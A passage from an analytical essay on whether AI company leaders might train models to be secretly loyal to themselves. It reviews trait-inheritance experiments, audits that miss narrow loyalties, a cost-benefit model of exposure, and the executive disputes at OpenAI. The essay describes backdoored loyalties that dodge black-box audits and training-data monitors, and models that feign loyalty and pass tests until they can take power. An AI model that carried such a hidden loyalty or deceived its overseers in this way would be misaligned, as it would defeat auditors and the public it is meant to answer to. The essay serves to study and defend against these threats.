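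After the sharp drop at the first handover, each generation kept on average about 90 per cent of the previous one's rate. This figure measures how much of the trait remained, whereas q in the formula is the chance of keeping the loyalty at all. The tenth generation still had a weak version of the trait. A loyalty that weakened in the same way might still exist after ten generations but be too weak to benefit its principal.

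The three chains were also favourable cases. The researchers chose two of the starting teachers because a high share of their answers passed the filter that kept only numbers. Another teacher preferred owls just as strongly but answered mostly in words, so almost nothing passed the filter and the trait disappeared. Yet all of the teachers looked identical when asked about animals.

A preference can also survive in a successor model without showing in what it says. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that accompanied every exchange in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, although measurements of its internal activity still showed traces of the preference. A loyalty like this would be harder for an auditor to notice. It might also fail to appear when the leader needed it, since a defence ministry would give the model quite different instructions from those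 of the company that trained it.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery and contempt for humanity, and then repeatedly trained new models on the outputs of earlier ones. The training data displayed the traits openly. When each cycle started again from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded, though with enough data one lasted for at least 20 cycles. Traits seldom grew stronger, and when they did, the models usually became less coherent.

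The exception was when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers, which could reliably strengthen a trait. A company that continually updates one model might therefore strengthen a hidden disposition without meaning to. This would only partly help a leader who had planted a loyalty, because the loyalty would become harder to hide as it grew.

### The gap between owls and loyalty

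None of these experiments shows a flexible secret loyalty surviving the move to a new base model. The rule about women's names comes closest, but it has one fixed trigger and one fixed response, and it lost three-quarters of its strength in a single handover. Dubiński and colleagues used such stand-ins because traits like secret loyalty are hard to elicit and measure reliably.

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from teacher to student through data that appears unrelated to it. But in the chain that Davidson and colleagues describe, the research system deliberately trains the loyalty into its successor, much as the leader's first systems did. It could choose the training material and wouldn't need the two models to share a base. So the failure of a preference for owls to pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen is poor evidence that a loyalty would be lost when a company changes its base model.

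These studies give some reason to doubt that a complex loyalty would pass to a new base model by accident, but they don't test deliberate inheritance. No model in them tried to make another model loyal to someone. How reliable deliberate inheritance would be probably depends on how good AI systems become at shaping the goals of other AI systems, which people trying to build safe AI also want to know.

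### Would inheritance help its author or trap him?

A cautious leader might see inheritance as a reason not to plant a loyalty at all. He could supervise the first generation of models closely, but he would depend on each generation to instruct the next, and he would know less and less about what they were passing on.

The loyalty might drift as it passes from one model to the next. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that teacher models with a preference for one colour also strengthened their students' preferences for similar colours. If loyalties blurred in the same way, devotion to a founder might turn into devotion to his company, or to chief executives in general. This is only an analogy, and a capable system that trained its successor deliberately might avoid such errors. But even if the loyalty were copied perfectly, an instruction to serve the leader's interests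 would be vague, because he may change his mind, quarrel with an ally or lose interest in a cause. A later model would have to decide whether to serve him as he is now or as he was when he planted the loyalty, and whether to follow his orders or its own idea of what is good for him.

At worst, the models might only pretend to be loyal, as OpenBrain's might have. Davidson and colleagues write that a coup staged with such models might succeed only until the models took power for themselves.

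Every generation also gives other people another chance to discover the loyalty. If each handover preserves it with probability 0.9 and auditors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in each new model, it would survive five generations undetected with probability (0.9 × 0.9)⁵, or about 0.35. Making the handovers 99 per cent reliable would raise this only to 0.56, because discovery would then be the main danger. Auditors' tools may improve in the meantime. The research in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), for example, aims to uncover inherited traits without knowing in advance what they are.

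A leader gains lasting control only if the loyalty passes to every successor, but auditors can expose him by finding it in any one generation. If the loyalty died out in the third generation, the first two could still be used as evidence against him for as long as the company kept copies. By then he might have left the company or come to regret the plan, and be unable to undo it.

This objection is weaker against a leader who wants only a few years of protection, since he needs only a few handovers. It also assumes that the risks stay the same across generations. Loyal research systems might check their successors and restore the loyalty if it was lost, which would raise q as the systems became more capable. The chances of discovery may not be independent either, because an auditor who missed the loyalty once would probably miss it again with the same methods. If so, the loyalty would be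 most at risk in the first handover or two, and could last a long time if it survived them.

A leader who had made a model secretly loyal to himself would find it hard to tell whether the loyalty had passed to its successor. Until his interests were at stake, the successor would behave normally whether or not it was loyal to him. He could test it, but the test would create new evidence against him.

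## Would a secret loyalty be worth the risk to a leader?

A company leader could have every motive described so far and still leave the models alone. Someone might expose him, or the model might turn out not to be loyal to him after all. An inequality can weigh these dangers against what he hopes to gain. A self-interested leader would plant a secret loyalty if

r × k × G > d × L + m × M + c

The left side is his expected gain. It is the chance that he would otherwise lose control of the company's AI (r), times the chance that the loyalty would work when he needed it (k), times the value he puts on keeping control (G). The right side is his expected loss. It is the chance of exposure (d) times the harm exposure would do him (L), plus the chance that the model is only pretending to be loyal (m) times the harm that would do him (M), plus the effort and the strain on his conscience (c).

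Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers in the table are only illustrations, based on assumed values of G = 100, L = 60, M = 100, k = 0.5 and c = 0.

| The leader's situation | r | d | m | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does he act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, with a loyalty that is risky to plant | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 15 | 22 | No |
| Insecure, with a loyalty that is safer to plant | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 15 | 8 | Yes |
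| Secure, with a loyalty that is safer to plant | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 8 | No |
| Likely to lose control, with a loyalty that is risky to plant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30 | 22 | Yes |

A leader would act only if he saw more than a 44 per cent chance of losing control at the higher cost, or 16 per cent at the lower cost. Auditors can therefore deter a moderately worried leader by raising d, but someone who is nearly sure of losing control may go ahead anyway. The leader in the second row comes out 7 points ahead, but his conscience would stop him if avoiding deceiving his colleagues mattered to him more than 7 per cent as much as having control.

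The quantities in the inequality depend on each other, although it treats them as independent. Suppose that 20 of the 60 points he would lose through exposure are the value of his job. If he has a 60 per cent chance of losing the job anyway, he would lose only about 48 points through exposure. A leader who expects dismissal therefore has less to lose from a secret loyalty, as well as more to gain.

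It also ignores how the risk builds up over time. A 5 per cent risk of exposure each year adds up to 23 per cent over five years and 40 per cent over ten. On AXRP, Tom Davidson imagined someone inventing a new test five years after a company had trained a secretly loyal model, and running it on a stored copy of the model. A leader who wanted protection for one difficult year would still have to worry about exposure long afterwards.

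The leader's decision depends on what he believes about these chances, and his beliefs could be badly wrong. Harm to everyone else affects his decision only as far as it troubles his conscience, so a scheme that ended in a coup could be worth the risk to him even if it was a disaster for the country.

### Who would find it?

In the May 2026 essay that set out the conditions for catastrophic harm, Banerjee also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned AI, whose goals nobody planted. He thinks defenders only need to make detection likely enough, and punishment severe enough, that a rational person wouldn't try to plant a loyalty. He gives five reasons for optimism, but some are less reassuring when the suspect runs the company.

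One risk to a leader is that a person has to start the scheme. Banerjee expects that person to give an automated researcher specific instructions in something close to ordinary language. Overseers could look for those instructions instead of trying to follow everything a very capable AI does, but this works only if somebody reads the chief executive's own conversations. *AI Integrity*, which Banerjee wrote with Onni Aarne, warns that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone with access to training could compromise the monitoring system itself.

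Banerjee also thinks a method for planting loyalties might provide a way to find them. Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker could plant loyalties in their own models and study the traces. He says this is possible but not necessarily likely. The most persuasive part of his argument is that the attacker will usually want to check whether the loyalty took hold, and if he can, others may be able to check in the same way. The assumption of equal resources is harder to accept, since a regulator investigating a leading company would probably have far less computing power.

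A third advantage comes from competition. If one company's model is loyal to its chief executive, a rival's model probably isn't loyal to that person, so a government could have models from several companies check each other's work. This wouldn't give the same assurance against misaligned goals, because the same technical difficulty could affect every company at once. The check also fails if one company pulls far ahead, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

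He then points out that defenders have to catch each culprit only once. An employee caught planting a loyalty would lose his job, might face prosecution and would never work at a leading AI company again, whereas catching one misaligned model does nothing to stop the next. These penalties should weigh heavily on a chief executive, who has a great deal to lose, but he risks losing his job only if somebody can dismiss him. A founder with most of the votes could survive a discovery that would end an engineer's career, at least until prosecutors became involved.

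Finally, the list of likely principals is short enough that auditors could test a model for loyalty to each person by name. A company's own chief executive would be one of the first names to try. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority people, including senior officials in hostile and allied states and the heads of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly treats a loyalty's specific target as something defenders can use.

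### What knowing the name is worth

An experiment published in May 2026 gives some idea of how much a name would help. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour one politician. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They were meant to encourage users who held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and otherwise to behave like any other assistant.

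The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of new test conversations that met this condition, whatever the model's size. It appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations where the user's views didn't fit, and at most 1 in 100 where the user favoured a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from the outside, using five questioning techniques and collecting 30 answers with each. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a hidden goal or a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 per cent of answers from the smallest model, 17 per cent from the middle one and 10 per cent from the largest. The other techniques exposed it in 0 to 13 per cent. An automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary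 ones, even when it had the name.

These detection rates, which Lamerton and Roger describe as low, are rates per answer, and an auditor can ask many questions. At a rate of 10 per cent, three of the 30 answers gave the loyalty away. An auditor who asked all 30 questions would have caught each of the three models. The untrained versions produced no genuine detections, so the auditor wouldn't have flagged a model that had no secret loyalty. This result is worse for a chief executive, whose name auditors would try early, than the paper's title suggests.

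The result was weaker for three further models, in which Lamerton and Roger mixed the examples of loyalty with a much larger amount of ordinary training data. Direct questions with the right name exposed the loyalty in one of 30 answers from each of two models and in none from the third. Auditors may have to guess the circumstances as well as the name. With 25 names, 100 circumstances and 20 automated audits of each combination, they would need 50,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger think such a search would cost too much unless auditors could first narrow it down.

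Checking the training data gave better results. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and rated how worrying each one was.

| Share of the data that taught the loyalty | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, how many taught the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 per cent | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25 per cent | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125 per cent | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that this method is reliable and should be a primary line of defence. But the counts are tiny. A sample of 100 would contain roughly 12, 6 and 3 such conversations, so the highest rating picked out about half of them at best. Still, one alarming conversation is enough to start an investigation. The larger problem is that somebody independent of the chief executive has to inspect the data. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker could prepare data that a monitor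 wouldn't flag, and the research agenda concludes that inspecting the content of training data isn't sufficient.

A company's own safety staff could also examine a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger didn't test this, but they think it may work better, since simple measurements of internal activity have exposed planted behaviour in other experiments. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* is more cautious, because every large model contains a lot of information about famous people, and it may be hard to distinguish a model that serves a chief executive from one that merely has information about him.

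Lamerton and Roger report that the loyalty often failed to appear when an automated auditor created its own conversations, which were less like the training examples. This limitation should worry a leader as much as any audit. Even when the auditor knew both the name and the circumstances, the three main models showed the loyalty in only 40 to 50 per cent of audits. The models trained on diluted data showed it in 3 of 300 audits across all levels of knowledge. Auditors will struggle to find a loyalty that rarely appears in unfamiliar situations, but it might also fail to appear when the leader needs it in an unfamiliar situation, such as a boardroom crisis or a government takeover. A leader who lowered d in this way might therefore lower k as well.

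The experiment tested a narrow loyalty with one purpose. Nobody has published a test of the flexible kind that a leader would find most useful, so the chance of discovering it is unknown. Davidson thinks this technical uncertainty could itself deter companies. He suggested on AXRP that, for most of the period in which AI takes over AI research, companies that assessed the risk honestly might conclude that they could get caught.

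### What would exposure cost?

L is hard to estimate because the law is unclear. Deceiving the state or a listed company's shareholders could lead to prosecution, but it is less clear that planting a loyalty is itself a crime. *AI Integrity* says that the US Economic Espionage Act plainly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. As far as they know, no court has applied it to an employee who subverted a model using authorized access.

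The Supreme Court has made it harder to prosecute a leader for this under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The court ruled six to three that he hadn't broken the Act, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A chief executive could make a similar argument about his company's training systems. Prosecutors might reply that the Act also covers unauthorised damage to computers, but they would have to show that the head of the company lacked authority to change its own model.

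A leader shouldn't take much comfort from this, because prosecutors who can't use one law often find another, and exposure could ruin him without a conviction. *AI Integrity* compares the danger from executives with the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen. Volkswagen is the closest case, because it also involved hidden behaviour in a product. The company sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In America, the scheme began with 2009 models and lasted until September 2015, after university researchers had measured emissions on the road. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American claims. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within a week of the scandal breaking, and American prosecutors later charged him with conspiracy. He denied wrongdoing.

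Volkswagen hid its cars' behaviour from regulators for about six years, and outsiders found it by testing the cars in conditions the company hadn't prepared for. Other such schemes may have stayed hidden, and nobody can count them. But denying involvement may not protect a leader. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive, denied it and still lost his job.

### What if the model only pretends?

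The other large risk is that the model may not be loyal to the leader at all. Kastner raises this problem in his story for the AI Futures Project about a chief executive who acts before the government can. From outside, a leader who seizes power with a loyal AI looks essentially the same as one whom an AI is using for its own ends. A disloyal AI would give good advice, remove obstacles and pass every test until it no longer needed him. Kastner suggests that the leader might have to be "unreasonably confident" in the AI's loyalty to go ahead, and hopes that this will put some people off.

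Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, made a similar case to Davidson. If a model can hide its loyalty to a chief executive from everyone else, it can presumably hide other goals from the chief executive. Filan said that even for a leader who was 95 per cent sure of his model, a 1 in 20 chance of hastening an AI takeover would be a poor gamble, because the heads of AI companies already seem to live comfortably.

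Davidson wasn't convinced. A model that can deceive its maker won't necessarily try to, and the company might have good evidence that it won't. The company's internal tests could also be much better than outside auditors' tests, so a model trained to pass the audits might still fail a harder internal test it wasn't trained for. He expects secret loyalties to become feasible before models can scheme successfully by themselves, because a large research effort can prepare a loyal model for its tests, whereas a scheming model would have to work everything out alone.

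He also asked what risk the loyalty would add. Suppose a company is about to release a model that it thinks has a 5 per cent chance of having hidden goals. If planting a loyalty raised this to 7 per cent, only the extra 2 percentage points should count against the plan, because the leader had already accepted the other 5. In the inequality, m would be 0.02 instead of 0.07.

Filan replied that a coup would also require the leader to deploy the model more widely than he otherwise would, for instance in the armed forces, where hidden goals could do more damage. Davidson agreed and thought this would restrain leaders who already worried about misaligned AI, but he expects companies to push their models into widespread use anyway. On that view, the argument would do less to deter leaders who don't have that worry, and they are the ones who most need deterring.

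How much the false-loyalty problem deters him also depends on M. The table sets M equal to the value of control, which is far too low for someone who thinks a disloyal AI might kill him and everyone else. If M were 1,000, the leader in the second row would need m to be below 1.2 per cent, so he would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of the model's loyalty. A leader who wanted power above everything else might also set G at 1,000, and then act despite a considerable risk. The problem is therefore most likely to deter a leader who fears AI and is fairly content with his life.

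### The dictator's version

Autocrats have faced a similar problem with people. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observes that a dictator can command almost anything except knowledge of what his subjects really think. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests sent him all their prizes, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. People were afraid to displease him, so he couldn't tell from their applause whether they liked his playing.

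*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models how repression makes public support less informative to a ruler. Let p be the probability that the ruler is popular. If he is, the public always appears to support him. If he isn't, it still appears to support him with probability q, which rises with repression. When he sees apparent support, he should believe he is popular with probability p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q). When q is close to 1, this is close to p, so he learns almost nothing from the support he sees.

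The same formula applies when a leader tests a model for loyalty to himself. Suppose he starts out 80 per cent sure that the training worked, and a loyal model always passes his test. If a disloyal model would pass one time in ten, a pass should make him about 98 per cent sure. If it would pass half the time, he should be about 89 per cent sure, and if it would always pass, he should stay at 80. The chance of false loyalty (m) would then be about 0.02, 0.11 or 0.20. If d is 0.05, his total expected loss is about 5, 14 or 23, against an expected gain of 15. The gain exceeds the loss in the first two cases but not in the third, so whether he should act could depend entirely on how good his test is.

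A leader who wants a secretly loyal model needs it to be good at passing other people's tests. The better it gets at this, the less he should trust his own tests, unless he has a method that the auditors lack, as Davidson argues he may. But a chief executive is seldom an expert in testing models, and he can't ask his safety staff to confirm a loyalty that he is hiding from them. He would have to rely on an accomplice or on another AI system, and then he would need to know whether he could trust that system.

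Gehlbach and colleagues find that repression doesn't always make a ruler less secure. A ruler who represses very little can trust the public support he sees. A very repressive ruler can't, but his security forces are so well prepared that he can easily mobilise them every time. The danger is greatest at moderate levels of repression, where an unpopular ruler may gamble that his support is real. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania, looked shocked when a crowd he was addressing in Bucharest in December 1989 began to jeer, and he was dead within four days.

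Rulers can ease the dilemma by holding elections that they partly control, which reveal some discontent without much risk of defeat. A leader with a secretly loyal model has no such option, since any independent test that could reassure him could also expose him. But researchers can partly inspect a model's internal activity, while Nero had no way to inspect the minds of the Greeks. The leader also wouldn't make the problem worse merely by becoming more powerful, because a model that deceived him would do so because something went wrong in training, not out of the fear that leads people to flatter a dictator.

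A dictator can also choose less able servants. Egorov and Sonin, in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, argue that a competent adviser is more dangerous to a ruler because the adviser can better judge which plotters to take seriously. Weak rulers therefore tend to appoint mediocre but loyal people. A company leader could likewise trust a less capable model, but it would also be less useful. With the numbers used here, cutting m from 0.1 to 0.05 would save him 5 points. If the weaker model also cut k from 0.5 to 0.3, he would lose 6.

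Egorov and Sonin add that a dictator can punish a traitor only if he survives. The head of an AI company faces this problem more acutely, because he can retrain a disloyal model while he is in charge but wants its loyalty for a time when he may not be.

### Cheaper ways to keep control

So far the inequality has compared planting a loyalty with doing nothing. A leader's most obvious other option is to get more votes, as Musk openly tried to do at Tesla. If more votes reduce his chance of losing control from 0.3 to 0.1, they are worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 to him, while the secret loyalty is worth only 15 before he subtracts any costs. He also doesn't have to hide his votes or rely on a model that might deceive him. He may have to spend money or make concessions to investors to get voting control, but once he has it, a secret loyalty would add only 5 points, which is less than even the lower cost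 in the table. However, a leader who can't be dismissed has less reason to behave well in other respects, which is bad for everyone else.

A chief executive could also keep the company's best AI for himself. On AXRP, Davidson said that an AI company has exclusive access to its newest systems by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get it. The chief executive could use the AI to prepare for a difficult board meeting or to anticipate a regulator's next move, and he could defend withholding it from others as ordinary caution about releasing a powerful model. But he would lose this protection once the company closed his account, and the AI could still be misleading him.

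Exclusive access might also make a secret loyalty more likely. Davidson thinks the most obvious use of it for someone planning a coup would be to ask how to get loyal systems into important institutions. A leader who at first wanted only a better adviser could end up with the means to do something worse.

A third possibility is to write the preference into the model specification. Kastner suggests that a specification could leave it unclear whether a model ultimately answers to the chief executive. Employees who noticed might be loyal to him, or might feel unable to object. He could describe the wording as a sensible rule for settling conflicting instructions. Public exposure would embarrass him, but he would be much harder to prosecute. If discovery were certain but the loss to him were only 10, that would still be slightly less than the expected loss of 12 from a 20 per cent chance of losing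 60.

If people can read a clause, they can also get it removed. Customers could leave, directors could demand a change, and a new owner could rewrite the document and retrain the model. So the clause would help a leader get his way while he was in office, but it would do little for one who expected to be forced out.

A founder who is dismissed keeps his shares, but a government that nationalised the company could take them. He might lose exclusive access and a favourable specification in either case. A secret loyalty could survive both events, which is its one real advantage over these open alternatives. It would appeal mainly to a leader who expected to lose his position and couldn't protect it openly, and he would have to take the risk before he knew whether he was right.

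## What do the words and conduct of actual AI executives show?

AI executives have left emails, sworn testimony, interviews and blog posts, and one of them owns a chatbot that looked up his opinions before answering. Nearly all of this material concerns power in some way, but not all of it is evidence that leaders want models secretly loyal to themselves. A leader who fears that a rival will become a dictator may not want to be one himself. Someone who wants control of a company can ask for it openly, and a person who misleads colleagues about a deal hasn't tampered with a model. There is very little evidence of anyone deliberately steering a model to favour its owner, which would come closest to a secret loyalty.

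### Fear of somebody else's dictatorship

OpenAI began partly out of fear of Google, which had bought Demis Hassabis's laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

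A month later Altman suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it to empower individuals, because a "distributed version of the future" seemed safest. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide, and he proposed Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Neither man mentioned that leaving the hard decisions to five people was in tension with distributing power.

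Musk's worry soon centred on DeepMind. He wrote in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he told an aide that no single company or person should control AI, and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI. By September 2017 his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman could treat the fear as common ground. They reminded Musk of his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and said they shared it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at any intellectual task.)

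The released emails, some of which are partly redacted, cite nothing Hassabis had said or done that would justify his rivals' fear that he would create an AGI dictatorship. He wasn't part of the correspondence. He has publicly argued for an international AGI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. That is roughly the opposite of what his rivals expected from him, though someone who wanted to be a dictator might say the same.

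The emails are good evidence that people at the top of the field took personal rule through AI seriously long before it was technically possible. They were writing privately and had little reason to exaggerate. At the time, OpenAI was best known for a program that beat a leading player at a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*. But their fear of such rule doesn't show that any of them wanted it. It led them to try to build the dangerous technology before others did, much as a chief executive might secretly make a model loyal to himself because he expected a colleague to do the same. Unlike that executive, OpenAI's founders announced what they were doing and invited the public to support it.

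### Musk's terms

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power. Musk and the other founders agreed that it should set up a for-profit company, then argued for about six weeks over who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published much of the correspondence while defending itself against Musk in court, so it chose what to include and how to describe it. OpenAI accuses him in its summary of demanding "absolute control", but Musk's own wording on 13 September was milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

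Musk could have kept his initial majority on the board for as long as he liked. He wanted the right to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats, so he would start with four votes out of seven. He expected the board to grow to 12 members and perhaps 16. At 16, his four seats would give him 25 per cent of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level". But he also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block an appointment, so Musk could have used his four votes to block every new director.

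He wrote that he was very tired and that the plan seemed only approximately right, so he may not have thought it through. He also accepted that if everyone they invited onto the board turned out to oppose them, "we should probably lose".

A week later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he told them he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control as the company approached AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so they saw no sense in building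 a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

Sutskever and Brockman doubted that anyone, including Musk himself, could be sure what Musk would want once he had the chance to become a dictator. They didn't accuse him of planning to become one. Eight years later, Davidson and colleagues similarly conjectured that motive depends on opportunity.

Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". In 2023, employees' threat to quit brought Altman back, which supports Musk's view. But Sutskever and Brockman may be right about a company whose AI systems can keep it running without its staff.

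Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to keeping it a non-profit, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for their start-up. He didn't respond to what they had said about control. In early 2018 he pressed for OpenAI to join Tesla, and when the others declined, he left.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman they couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected with his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* presents these questions as an early sign of the quarrels that followed. Sutskever and Brockman also credited Altman with standing his ground on long-term control of AGI, an issue they had been ready to ignore because their shares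 seemed generous enough. Altman told the group that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and had found them childish at times.

The power struggle ended with Altman as chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Six years later, Sutskever tried to remove him.

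The 2017 emails are the best documentary evidence that the head of an AI company wanted personal control over very advanced AI. Some of the evidence is in Musk's own words, and the rest comes from colleagues who hoped to keep working with him. But he asked in writing for shares, board seats and a title, and the people he asked were free to refuse and eventually did. He was just as open in 2025 when he told Tesla's investors that he wanted a strong influence over its future robots, and he again settled on about 25 per cent.

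### What the trial settled

Musk sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a charity that he said they then turned into a business, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He asked the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and order up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, Michigan Public reported. The judge and jury were supposed to decide whether the founders' dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust and, if so, whether Altman and Brockman had violated it, Fortune (2026) explained.

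They never got that far. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact.

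The court therefore made no finding on whether anyone had deceived Musk, or on whether he had wanted to run OpenAI alone. The trial is useful mainly for the material it brought out, which included emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), as well as the testimony in which Sutskever and Mira Murati questioned Altman's honesty. But the case was about money, titles and promises, not how anyone had trained a model, and each side had an interest in making the other look hungry for power.

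### The *New Yorker* profile

A month before the verdict, the *New Yorker* published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a 16,000-word profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed how Altman presents his products to investors, regulators and world leaders in an episode of *Lawfare Daily*. In a longer interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz said they had talked to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself many times.

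The reporters found an accumulation of smaller episodes rather than a single damning fact. Marantz said these episodes persuaded Sutskever that Altman shouldn't be the one with "his finger on the button". People told the reporters that Altman had concealed financial interests and had misled directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. According to Marantz, Altman publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 while privately negotiating for the same contract.

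Farrow said that OpenAI's leadership had once considered a plan to offer AGI to the highest international bidder, playing the United States, China and Russia against each other. Some employees threatened to quit, and the plan was never carried out. OpenAI told the reporters that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. If the account is right, it is a small example of human staff acting as a check on their leaders, which obedient AI researchers might not do.

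Farrow judged Altman less harshly than the critics who call him Machiavellian. He had the impression that Altman works out what the person he is talking to wants and says he wants it too. David Remnick, who conducted the interview, recalled Altman saying that he cared more about power than money, and asked what Altman's grand ambition was. Farrow didn't name one and went back to Altman's habit of agreeing with people.

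The reporters also found that Altman's rivals, including intermediaries for Musk, had been spreading very serious claims about Altman's private life. They spent months checking the claims and found no evidence for them. (Musk declined an interview, though his intermediaries responded to some of what the profile says about this.) Some opinions about the character of AI executives are spread to hurt a competitor, which is a reason to be cautious about using them as evidence.

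Altman told Farrow that he had experienced some problems of this kind, which he linked to being a people pleaser, and that he had changed over time. He replied more fully in a blog post in April, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. The Decoder reported that Altman connected the attack with a recent critical profile, which he had at first dismissed as "incendiary". He admitted past mistakes and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words.

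Altman also compared the struggle over AGI to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts whoever wants it. It "makes people do crazy things", he wrote, in a passage that PC Gamer quotes. The ring stood for the all-consuming idea of being the one who controls AGI, not AGI itself. He proposed sharing the technology widely, so that no small group of companies has control, and working through a democratic process that would be "messy and slower than we’d like" (quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*).

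If the accusations in the profile were all true, they would suggest that Altman feels little guilt about misleading colleagues, and so lacks one restraint that might hold a leader back. They wouldn't show that he wanted a secretly loyal model, or that he could keep one hidden. People say they caught him in inconsistencies by comparing notes, and Sutskever spent about a year writing them down. A leader whose colleagues already watch him this closely would have more trouble than most finding an accomplice he could trust.

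Marantz thinks Altman, Musk and Amodei each see the competition for AGI as so important that almost anything is worth doing to win it. This is one reporter's interpretation of what the three men think. If he is right, it matters more to the question of motive than anything about Altman's honesty, because it would mean that all three value control very highly.

### Amodei's warning about companies like his own

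In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". After a passage on authoritarian governments, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He pointed out that these companies control large data centres, know better than anyone how to use the strongest models, and in some cases can influence tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He said they could use their products to "brainwash" these customers, and he thought the companies' governance deserved a lot of scrutiny.

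In an interview the following month, he said there was "a certain randomness" in how a few people had ended up leading companies that might soon power much of the economy. He said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with this concentration of power, which had come about almost by accident (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei's example of a company manipulating its customers overlaps only partly with secret loyalty. A company could adopt such manipulation as policy with the board's full agreement, and nobody would have to hide anything from colleagues. In these passages, he doesn't describe a chief executive who turns a model against his own company.

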